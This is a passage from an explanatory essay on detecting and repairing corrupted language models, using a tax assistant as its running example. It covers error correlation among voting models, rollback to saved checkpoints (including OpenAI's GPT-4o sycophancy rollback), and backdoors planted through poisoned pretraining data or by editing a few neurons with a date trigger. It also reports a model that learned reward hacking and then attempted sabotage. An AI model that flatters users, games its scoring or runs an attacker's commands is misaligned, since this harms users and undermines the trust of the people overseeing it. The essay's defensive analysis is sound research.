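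Their analysis also shows that unanimity can be less reassuring than it seems. Suppose all the judges tend to accept the same bad claims, but approve good claims for different reasons and occasionally reject one by mistake. A unanimous vote may then be a sign that the claim is bad.

Another approach is to examine the reasons behind the votes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compare the systems' reasoning step by step and find the points where it diverges. Another model, the auditor, then decides which branch is better supported. On average, this method was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On one set of school mathematics problems, it recovered the correct answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong but at least one system was right.

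However, all three methods rely on known answers. Turkmen and colleagues need them to estimate what each model contributes, Li and Hai need them to measure error rates, and Yang and colleagues trained their auditor on cases where they knew which branch was right. An auditor can check a step in arithmetic by looking only at that step. But if one assistant has read that the allowance is 10,000 and another that it is 12,000, the auditor can't find a mistake in either line of reasoning and has to look up the allowance.

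### Disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement between systems is useful even when a vote can't be trusted to pick the right answer. If two assistants give different figures for an allowance, at least one figure is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, just as a contradiction within one assistant's answers doesn't. A third system helps only if it is independent enough of the other two. If two of the three learned from the same misprinted guide, they will outvote the one that has the correct figure.

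An adviser can settle the disagreements by looking up the law, but correlation between the assistants' errors affects this process. Suppose assistants A and B each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong.

| Correlation r | Both wrong | They disagree | Share of A's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 1.8% | 9% |

As correlation rises, disagreement exposes fewer of A's errors. But exactly one system is wrong in each disagreement, and since both have the same error rate, A is wrong in half of them at every level of correlation. An adviser who reads only disagreements therefore finds an error by A half the time, compared with one time in ten for questions chosen at random. Comparing systems can thus reveal many more errors with the same small trusted sample, even if the systems are too alike for a vote to be reliable.

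Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement. With r = 0.5, two assistants are both wrong on about 6% of the questions they agree on. A company that treated their shared answer as correct would count these errors as successes. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

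A change in the rate of disagreement can reveal corruption that begins after the systems are in use. If two assistants have disagreed on 9% of legal questions for a year and suddenly disagree on 20%, then at least one of them has changed, or the law has. Comparing each assistant with a saved earlier version would show which had changed, but not which one's answers were correct.

### What would settle the question

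It would be most useful for the tax company to measure how often its candidate systems are wrong on the same cases. For this it would need questions like those its clients ask, with answers that advisers had checked independently of all the systems. It would record how often both systems in each pair were wrong and use this to calculate r. It would also record how often all the systems were wrong at once, since the pairwise rates do not determine that.

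This is practical when errors are common. If two systems each have a 10% error rate, 500 checked questions should produce about five shared errors if the systems are independent and about 28 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a difference that would be hard to miss. With a 1% error rate, it would take about 5,000 questions to get a similar number of shared errors. Knight and Leveson could use a million inputs because they had a trusted program to supply the answers.

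The answer key has to be checked carefully, because mistakes in it make systems look more alike than they are. If 2% of the recorded answers are wrong and every system gives the true answer to those questions, the company will count an extra 2% of questions as shared errors. One item in the Colombian test had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one of the 15 models chose the recorded answer.

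Li and Hai show that such measurements can predict how a committee will perform. They estimated error rates and correlations on half of their questions and used them to predict the losses of different voting rules on the other half. The predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in losses, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independent errors. Both halves came from the same sets of questions, so the estimates may not carry over to a different kind of question.

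These measurements also cover only the ordinary mistakes of presumably sound models, and deliberate or widespread corruption might spread differently. To find out, researchers could train several models from different starting weights on partly overlapping collections of documents, with the same false tax rules placed in one of the collections, and let some of the models learn from others' output. The researchers would know the true rules, so they could count how many models learned the false ones. If only the models trained on the altered documents did, a vote could correct the fault as long as those models were in the minority. If models that weren't trained on those documents also learned the false rules, the company would need to know how its suppliers had trained their systems before it could count those systems as separate votes.

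## The view that a saved earlier version can be restored

If every assistant on the market has learned the same false tax rule, a vote among them will return the false rule. A copy that a developer saved before the rule entered the training data would still give the right answer. Developers call such a copy a checkpoint. It holds the model's weights from one moment in training or use, and replacing the current system with an earlier checkpoint is called a rollback. A developer can roll back without knowing what went wrong or where the fault is in the weights, as long as it knows when the assistant was last sound and kept a copy from that time.

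### Why a copy can last

A model's weights are a list of numbers, so a computer can copy them exactly. Building on this, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do practically any mental work a person can, would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals without losing any information. They also argue that institutions run by such AI could pursue those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

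Supporters of this view point out that a file can hold whatever makes a digital system act as it does, even if nobody can put its goals into words. A written constitution, by contrast, holds only words, which later readers may interpret differently. Error correction can keep the file exact, and copies in distant places can survive a local disaster.

A few extra copies can protect a model's stored weights from random errors. A model with about 60 billion weights takes up roughly 10¹² bits. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, and at each check a program sets every bit to the value found in most copies. With three copies, about three bits will be wrong after a check. With five, the chance of even one wrong bit is about one in 100,000, and with seven it is about one in 30 billion. This is the same method as von Neumann's repeated vote, but it works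 much better for files than for answers because disks in different buildings fail more or less independently.

A stored system may face situations its makers never considered, and a system that keeps learning to handle them may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the old copy, describing the new situation to it and asking for its judgement. The tax company could start its January copy, show it a new statute and ask how the statute applies. Each consultation starts from the same file, so nothing the copy learns in one carries over to the next.

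The essay claims that this kind of stability is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. It assumes that developers can build systems that reliably pursue the goals the developers choose. It accepts that outside forces, such as a rival power or a natural catastrophe, could end the arrangement.

The first assumption matters most to someone trying to correct a corrupted system, because error correction would preserve an allowance of 12,000 just as well as one of 10,000. The argument also concerns goals, which an owner may want to keep fixed for a very long time, whereas much of a tax assistant's usefulness comes from knowledge that has to change every year.

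### What has to be saved

An earlier assistant can be put back into service with just its weights and any standing instructions and document collections it used. Finding the cause of a fault, or training a new version without that fault, requires more than these materials.

| What the company saves | What it can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Put the earlier assistant back into service |
| Training data | Train again without a bad batch |
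| Training code, settings and random numbers | Repeat the original training closely enough to compare results |
| Feedback models and the ratings behind them | Check whether the scoring was at fault |
| Records of origin | Trace which batches and later models a bad document reached |

Feedback models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, are easy to overlook. If swapped rating buttons corrupted one, retraining the assistant with it would reproduce the same fault, even if the training documents were clean.

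*AI Data Security* (2025), official guidance from the US National Security Agency and five agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, focuses mainly on records. It recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but never alter them. The owner signs the original data, and anyone who revises the data signs the revision. This signing requirement covers the human ratings used in reinforcement learning. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the whole database. The guidance also calls for retesting the model whenever new data or user feedback goes into it.

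A record of origin does not show that a document is correct. The NSA guidance itself makes this point about labels that track where media files come from. An entry reading "popular guide, downloaded 3 March" would be accurate even though the guide misprints an allowance. The record becomes useful once someone notices the misprint, because the company can then look up every batch and model that the guide reached.

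Companies that buy a model have to rely on its developer for much of this. The guidance advises them to ask for a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material, but such a certificate does not cover problems the developer has not discovered.

Developers can also sign the finished weights. A digital signature shows whether a file has changed since it was published and, unlike a checksum alone, who published it. The practice still seems to be developing. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report, lists origin checks, a restriction to trusted publishers and cryptographic signatures among the protections Microsoft is working on for Foundry, its AI platform.

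In a November 2026 attack on ordinary software, someone published two malicious versions of an official Microsoft package, which stole passwords and access keys from developers' machines, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). The attacker uploaded the second version after the package index had already quarantined the first. Developers could easily restore a clean version because everyone knew that 1.26.0 was the last one, but reinstalling it could not recover the stolen keys. Similarly, a tax company that restores the January version of its AI assistant still has to find the clients who filed wrong returns in March using the corrupted version.

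### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI publicly rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update in unusual detail. It combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

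Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its fixed test sets, which cover areas including mathematics, coding and personality, generally gave good results. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the update.

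The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Many users complained, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that the model had supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly.

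The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version first and paying users were due to get it later on 29 April.

In its first public explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates.

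The user trial was a poor check for this fault. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. The people who caught the problem, including the uneasy testers, were comparing the model with their own idea of how it should behave.

This was also about as easy as a rollback can be, because only three days passed between the end of the rollout and the start of the rollback, OpenAI knew exactly which version to restore, and that version was not yet badly out of date. Even so, OpenAI's launch tests could not have shown how sycophantic the older version was, and the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. People found the restored version acceptable, but that is a lower standard than being sound.

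### Keeping copies for longer than the dwell time

Dwell time is the time between the start of a corruption and its discovery. It was a few days for GPT-4o, but it could easily be much longer for a fault that doesn't annoy users. Suppose the tax company saves its assistant every week and deletes each copy after 90 days. If it discovers a fault that began 120 days ago, all its copies contain it. In general, the company has to keep each copy for at least the dwell time plus the interval between copies, because the last clean copy may be almost a full interval older than the fault.

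Limited storage is a weak reason to delete saved copies early. A model with 60 billion weights is about 120 gigabytes, so a year of daily copies would fit on a few large hard drives. The harder problem is that nobody knows in advance how long corruption will go undetected.

Cases from ordinary computer security suggest that an intrusion could realistically go undetected for several months. *Microsoft Detects "SesameOp" Backdoor Using OpenAI's API as a Stealth Command Channel* (The Hacker News, 2025) describes intruders who had kept access to a victim's systems for several months before Microsoft found them in July 2025. Known cases are probably a biased guide, though, because, as the computing policy writer Banerjee notes, the most successful sabotage operations are the ones nobody hears about.

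An attacker may also be able to choose the dwell time. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* described how someone could plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network. In one demonstration of this technique, called Lazarus, the backdoor stayed inactive until the date reached 2027, then made the model issue a command to download and run the attacker's code. If an attacker knew that the tax company kept copies for one year, they could set the trigger date two years ahead, and every clean copy would be gone before the backdoor activated.

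Some corruption starts so early that there is almost no earlier version to restore. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then used entirely clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally when it was not. The attack still sometimes worked when only five parts per million of the original data were poisoned.

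Restoring any checkpoint from the later, clean stage of training would leave this backdoor in place. The owner would have to return to a point before the model was trained on the poisoned documents, and if those were scattered throughout the original data, that would mean discarding nearly all of the training. A company that builds on someone else's model may never have had a clean copy. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) report in *Trained to betray* that poisoned checkpoints, like poisoned datasets, can lead coding agents to run malicious commands.

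### Choosing among the copies

A clean copy helps only if someone can identify it. This is easy once the fault is known. Suppose an adviser discovers that the assistant wrongly refuses a home-office deduction, and the company has 365 daily copies. The adviser asks the middle copy about the deduction. If the answer is wrong, the fault began by then, and if it is right, the fault began later. By halving the range each time, the adviser can find the last good copy in about nine tests, provided that the fault never disappeared once it had begun.

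There is no such question to ask about an unknown fault. The NSA guidance's rule of thumb for judging from performance alone is that a slow decline suggests drift and an abrupt change suggests an attack. This works badly for tax law. Many tax rules change on the same day, so ordinary drift can look like an attack, and an attacker could add false rules gradually so that the damage looks like drift. A backdoor would cause no visible change until someone used it.

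An earlier copy is more helpful for detecting direct tampering, because the company can compare the two sets of weights number by number. Lazarus needs no retraining, and ordinary evaluations may miss it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, as saying that advanced AI agents can spot such edits if asked, but need the original weights to do so reliably. Legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights a little, whereas the planted neurons involve large changes in a few places. Microsoft therefore advises owners to compare every checkpoint with the model it is supposed to come from, before deployment and after each update.

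There is little public evidence so far about how well such audits work. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for using AI agents as auditors. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an auditor would catch an attacker who was trying to avoid detection. Comparing weights should also reveal much less about poisoned data, because ordinary training puts the resulting fault into the model and probably spreads it across many weights. And if the original model was corrupt, a perfect match with it doesn't show that the model being checked is sound.

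The archive needs protection too. An attacker who uses Lazarus needs permission to change stored weights, and the same permission may extend to the saved copies. Keeping some copies offline and storing their checksums separately would stop an attacker with one stolen account from reaching everything.

### When the clean copy is out of date

Suppose the tax company finds that a fault makes 4% of its assistant's answers wrong and that its last clean copy is six months old. The legislature changes 12% of the rules each year, so about 6% of the rules in that copy are out of date. If clients ask about all the rules equally often, restoring the copy would raise the number of wrong answers from 40 to about 60 in every 1,000.

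With a fault that affects a share f of answers, restoring a copy that is t years old reduces the number of wrong answers only if

0.12 × t < f

If the fault affects 4% of answers, restoring a saved copy is therefore worthwhile only if the copy is less than four months old. If it affects 10%, the copy can be up to ten months old.

A defender of rollback can reply that this counts the two kinds of error as equally bad, when one is much easier to manage. The legislature publishes the rules it changes, so the company could identify the 60 affected questions and send them to advisers, who would need about 20 hours at 20 minutes each. Nobody has a list of the corrupted answers, so advisers would have to check all 1,000 of the current assistant's answers to find the 40 wrong ones, which would take more than 300 hours.

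This reply seems right for tax law, and it could justify a rollback even when the old copy gives more wrong answers. But the reply depends on the list of changes being nearly complete. A court can change how a rule applies without changing its text, and a new definition of "employee" may affect dozens of rules that the legislature did not amend. The reply is much weaker in fields where nobody publishes the changes, such as medical practice or current slang.

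Sending questions to advisers is also only temporary, because the list grows by about one percentage point a month. Eventually the company has to teach the old copy the new law, and this may bring the fault back because the last six months of training material includes whatever caused it. If the company retrains on all of that material, it will probably recreate the assistant it has just removed.

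Good records of where material came from make relearning much safer. If the company knows that a particular guide caused the fault, it can leave out that guide and everything derived from it. If it doesn't know the cause, it could retrain on the official text of the new laws alone, but it would lose six months of examples of how clients ask about them. Another option, which again requires a test that shows the fault, is to add the saved material back one month at a time and test the assistant after each addition. The month in which the fault returns contains its cause, or at least the final part of that cause.

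Material that the corrupted assistant helped to produce needs care. Clients spent those six months rating its answers, and advisers may have copied its wording into their notes. Removing the visibly wrong parts may not be enough, since Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pass on its faults through data that looked harmless. A fault in the training process will also return even if the documents are clean. If OpenAI had restored the old GPT-4o and repeated the same update, it would presumably have got the same sycophantic model. Repairing the current weights would keep the six months of learning, but it may miss faults that no test reveals.

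### Saved data and model collapse

A company with no clean checkpoint can still train a new model if it has kept clean data. The best-known evidence for keeping original data comes from experiments on model collapse.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it generate a replacement dataset. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, performance declined only slightly.

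A simple calculation shows why replacing the data does so much damage. Suppose a program estimates the average and variance of 100 measurements, draws 100 new ones from a normal distribution with those values, and repeats the process using only the new ones. It computes the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, which is 1% too low on average. The losses compound, so extreme values become rare first, and after 100 rounds the expected variance is only about 37% of the original.

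Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually add generated data to the data they already have. They analysed linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each round's generated data replaces the old data, the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. If the data accumulates, the new data in round i makes up only 1/i of the total and its contribution to the error shrinks as 1/i², so the total error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first round's error. After ten rounds, the error is ten times the first round's with replacement and at most about 1.55 times with accumulation. Experiments with language and image models showed a similar pattern.

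Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) later found in *Strong Model Collapse* that, in a regression setting, even a small fixed share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an error can stay bounded without continuing to fall. The bound is more relevant to a company that wants to recover an earlier level of quality, but a company that expects to keep improving by generating more data has reason to worry about the later finding.

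The tax company should therefore keep the statutes, client questions and advisers' answers that it collected before the assistant existed, though these can still contain ordinary mistakes. Later material may include the assistant's own output, which would be difficult to separate from the rest without records of origin.

A saved dataset can be worse than its live source. The NSA guidance describes an attack on Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its pages at known times. An attacker can insert false text just before a snapshot, and the saved version keeps it after editors correct the live page. Analysts estimated that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The guidance suggests taking snapshots in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

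Original data also goes out of date. If 12% of rules change each year at random, about 47% of those in the tax company's original data will have changed at least once within five years. Keeping the old answers in every training run would help the assistant retain information about unusual trades and the ways clients describe them, but would also keep training it on outdated law. The company could label each old answer with when it was correct, but it would need someone who knew when each rule had changed.

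## Whether repair reaches corruption that the tests miss

A company that has no usable saved copy must repair the weights it has. Suppose an adviser finds that the tax assistant wrongly refuses home-office deductions, and the company retrains the assistant until it allows them. The test that exposed the fault also shows whether the retraining worked. But if the same bad documents also planted a backdoor, no test reveals it before the repair, and none can show whether retraining removed it.

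Views differ on whether a repair can remove corruption that the tests miss. If it can, an owner could repair every suspect system as a precaution, and failing to detect corruption would matter much less.

### Removing a fault without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case that repair can reach corruption that the tests miss. It proves that an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, including the cryptographically hidden kind described earlier. The researchers compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none.

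Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts modulo n, so results wrap round to 0 on reaching n. Let n be 100, and suppose the program is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. A user wants to know 17 + 25 but can't tell whether that is one of the bad inputs.

The user draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 60, and asks the program for 17 + 60, which is 77. Next the user asks for 25 − 60, which is −35 and wraps round to 65. Finally, the user asks for 77 + 65, which is 142 and wraps round to 42. The added 60 and the subtracted 60 cancel out, so the result is 17 + 25 whatever number the user drew.

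The program may be wrong about 17 + 25, but the user hardly ever asks it that question. All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result. If n is large, 101 rounds cut the chance of a wrong answer from 15% to about 1%, and more rounds cut it further. With n = 100 there are only 100 numbers to draw, so a few sums may stay wrong however often the user repeats the procedure.

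The user never learns which inputs were bad. An attacker can choose which sum to corrupt but can't predict the random numbers, and corrupting enough inputs to defeat the procedure would make the program noticeably inaccurate. Adding a little noise to each input, a precaution mentioned earlier, is a weaker defense against such an attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the attacker can corrupt every input close to the chosen one, whereas their procedure tests the program on inputs from across the whole range.

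### Why the assumption falls on the truth

The procedure works because a known rule of addition connects each sum to many others, and that rule holds whoever wrote the program. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore base their security assumption on the ground truth and assume nothing about the model. The model does have to be right on most inputs, but the owner can check this. The check requires a small random sample of answers known to be correct, which doesn't have to include the corrupted case.

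Parts of tax law have this kind of structure. Suppose the tax is 20% of income above an allowance of 10,000. The assistant gives the tax on 31,000 as 4,200 and the tax on 37,000 as 5,400. A straight line through those two points gives 6,000 for an income of 40,000. If someone has planted a fault that makes the assistant answer 3,000 for an income of exactly 40,000, the company can get the right figure from the line without knowing about the fault.

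Suppose the assistant has learned an allowance of 12,000. It gives 3,800 and 5,000 for the same two incomes, and the line gives 5,600 for an income of 40,000, which is 400 too low. All its answers contain the same error, so combining them preserves it. The method can remove rare faults from a mostly sound model, but a model with large-scale corruption doesn't meet the method's main condition.

The theorem for straight-line relationships works much the same way when each case has many measurements. The owner asks the model about random points on a line through the case of interest, extrapolates from the answers to that case, repeats this several times and takes the median. More measurements don't require more questions, but they can magnify small errors in the model. The repaired answer is guaranteed to be within δ of the truth only if the model is within δ/(20n) of it on most inputs, where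 n is the number of measurements. With 50 measurements, an error of 1 in the original model could become an error of 1,000 in the repaired answer.

An improved version reduces this growth if the owner has some correct examples and the noise in them is harmless. The growth is far worse for curved relationships. If the true relationship is a polynomial of degree d in n measurements, the error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)<sup>d</sup>, ignoring constants. For 50 measurements and d = 3, that factor is 91 million. These are worst cases, but a guarantee this loose is of little use to a tax company.

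For yes-or-no questions, Goldwasser and colleagues' method can rebuild the whole model if the correct answers follow a limited number of strong patterns, as they do for a short decision tree. Any sufficiently accurate model must contain all those patterns, whatever else an attacker has added. The owner extracts the strong patterns from the suspect model and measures the strength of each one on trusted examples. The rebuilt model may still make mistakes, but it is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor, so an attacker can no longer choose where those mistakes occur.

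For a tree that uses at most three yes-or-no questions per case, the guarantee applies only if the suspect model is wrong in no more than about 0.04% of cases. It also requires every combination of inputs to be equally likely, which is not true of real tax clients.

No method of this kind can work for every truth. If each of a million entries in a table is set to yes or no by a coin toss, knowing 999,999 of them reveals nothing about the last, so anyone who doubts that entry has to look it up. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when the truth has no structure, questioning the suspect model is no more useful than collecting the same number of fresh correct examples, so repair has no advantage over retraining. They cite a similar result by Christiano and colleagues for owners who can also read the model's code and weights.

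Much of tax law is like the coin-toss table. The legislature could have set the allowance at 10,000 or at 12,000, and the other rules don't determine which. So although the theorem shows that repair without detection is possible in principle, it covers only a small part of what the assistant has to know.

### Retraining on clean data

Further training on clean data, which owners often hope will remove a fault, may leave a backdoor in place. If none of the clean examples contains the backdoor's trigger, the triggered behaviour doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't directly push the weights away from it. The behaviour may still fade as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

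*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, described earlier, tested this by putting models that had first learned from text that was 0.1% poisoned through three stages of clean training. The stages taught the models, in turn, to imitate good answers, to favour answers that people preferred and to complete computer tasks for a reward. In the largest model, the later stages did essentially nothing to remove one version of the attack, which succeeded on 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

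| Model size (weights) | Success with a trigger that occurs in ordinary requests | Success with a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the attacker's command. A model that produced the command in only 8% of its attempts at each prompt would also score about 93%. The measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it doesn't show how often the model misbehaves in a single attempt. At the lowest poisoning rate, five parts per million, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run.

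Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. After the initial training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a different attack that partly survived fine-tuning. Researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo planted a backdoor in a model, then fine-tuned the model on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. The attack worked nearly every time before fine-tuning and about 40% of the time afterwards. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a fine-tuned model that had never had the backdoor. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* warns that buyers therefore can't rely on fine-tuning a purchased model on their own curated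 data to clean it.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the bias. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%.

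Clean training removed more of the fault from larger models in one study and less in the other. Graf and colleagues measured a general preference, while Hu and colleagues measured a response to a trigger. A preference may be easier to disturb because it can influence many ordinary answers, including those that the clean examples correct. This is a guess, and the two studies also used different training and mostly different model sizes.

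The kind of clean data matters too, at least when it is mixed with the poison from the start. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed number of poisoned ones could strengthen the poison's effect when both were of the same kind. When the clean data was general instructions instead, the model almost never picked up the unwanted trait.

Clean retraining weakens some hidden faults, but an owner who can't trigger the fault can't tell whether the trigger still works 40% of the time or never. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before it carries them out. The tax company could require an adviser's approval before the assistant files a return, which would limit the harm from a backdoor but not remove it.

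### Using a known fault to reach an unknown one

Repair is much easier once someone has found the trigger. The owner can add the trigger to ordinary questions and train the model to answer as it would without the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines the task this way and assumes the owner already knows the trigger. The model's own untriggered behaviour serves as the reference, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

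The results can be very good. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that identifies the trigger, then guides a repair with 512 ordinary prompts that have no recorded answers. Averaged over twelve groups of tests, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while a score for general usefulness barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. But this works only if the untriggered behaviour is sound. If the tax assistant wrongly gives the allowance as 12,000 with or without the trigger, making the two answers match changes nothing.

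Some researchers try to disable backdoors with unknown triggers by planting a backdoor of their own. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) builds on the idea that backdoors with the same purpose may share internal mechanisms. For example, any backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests must somehow stop it from refusing them. If the planted backdoor and a hidden one share that step, interfering with it through the planted one could also disable the hidden one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests for such side effects in models with eight planted backdoors, which trigger behaviors ranging from switching to French to writing in capitals. The researchers remove one backdoor at a time and measure how the others change.

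In the Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, Antipov (2026) describes a related method that needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. Researchers train backdoors with different triggers into several copies of the suspect model, then look for components that all these backdoors affect. They suppress those components and briefly retrain the model on ordinary tasks to restore its quality. Antipov reports that this removed several kinds of backdoor, including one that added dangerous code to programs.

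This is probably the most promising practical way to reach faults that nobody can see. The owner doesn't need to know what the fault is, but must assume that it works like faults the owner can plant. That assumption is plausible for backdoors, which all need something to trigger the behaviour, but much less plausible for a wrong allowance, which the model may store in the same way as a right one.

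### Two repairs of broad misbehaviour

Some corruption is easy to notice but spreads too widely for anyone to test all of it. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code could make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning such models on just a few hundred harmless examples could restore their good behaviour.

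They also found an internal pattern, which they linked to a "toxic persona", that strongly influenced the misbehaviour. So little data may have been enough because the narrow training mostly strengthened a pattern the model already had, leaving its earlier good behaviour in the weights and easy to bring back.

Another 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, had a less reassuring result. A model learned to reward hack on programming tasks, which means it got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the tasks. As it learned this, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage.

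The researchers then trained the model towards good behaviour using ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled chats, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks, where it used tools. A developer who had tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the repair had worked.

The two results are compatible because good behaviour, like bad behaviour, can spread from a few examples, but it may not spread to every setting where the system works. This training also worked in agent tasks when Anthropic used more varied prompts. Telling the model during the original training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable also prevented the wider misbehaviour, but that doesn't help an owner whose model is already corrupt.

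The more hopeful lesson is that repair requires examples from each setting, which are far easier to find than examples of each fault. If the tax assistant both answers questions and files returns, the company should use both kinds of work in the repair and in later tests. Neither study shows that this would reach a deliberately hidden backdoor.

### Removing the effect of bad data

Sometimes an owner finds only part of the bad data. *Corrective unlearning* means removing the harmful effects of corrupted data from a trained model, including the effects of bad examples that nobody has identified. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) defined the problem. Earlier work on unlearning was mostly about privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their records and the company knows exactly which ones to delete.

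Finding only some of the poisoned training data can be almost useless. Suppose an attacker placed 1,000 poisoned documents in an assistant's training data and the company finds 700. It deletes them and retrains the assistant from the beginning, which is the most thorough kind of unlearning possible. But 300 poisoned documents remain, and in the experiments described earlier, about 250 were enough to poison models of every size tested. Removing 70% of the poisoned documents may therefore not weaken the backdoor at all.

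Goel and colleagues found that most existing methods, including retraining without the identified examples, worked only when most of the bad data had been identified. One method had limited success when only a small part had been. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models and found that they failed against several kinds of poisoning, even with ample computing power.

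Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, take a different approach that needs none of the original data. The owner deliberately makes the corruption worse, measures how the weights change and then moves them in the opposite direction. If θ is the corrupted model's weights and θ′ is its weights after further training on corrupted examples, the repaired weights are

θ − α(θ′ − θ)

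where α sets the size of the correction. If the extra training moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.58, for example, and α is 1.5, the repaired weight is 0.50 − 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.38. The method applies the same α to every weight. For a backdoor, Mozafari and colleagues use the smallest α that reduces the attack's success rate to 1% on their own examples.

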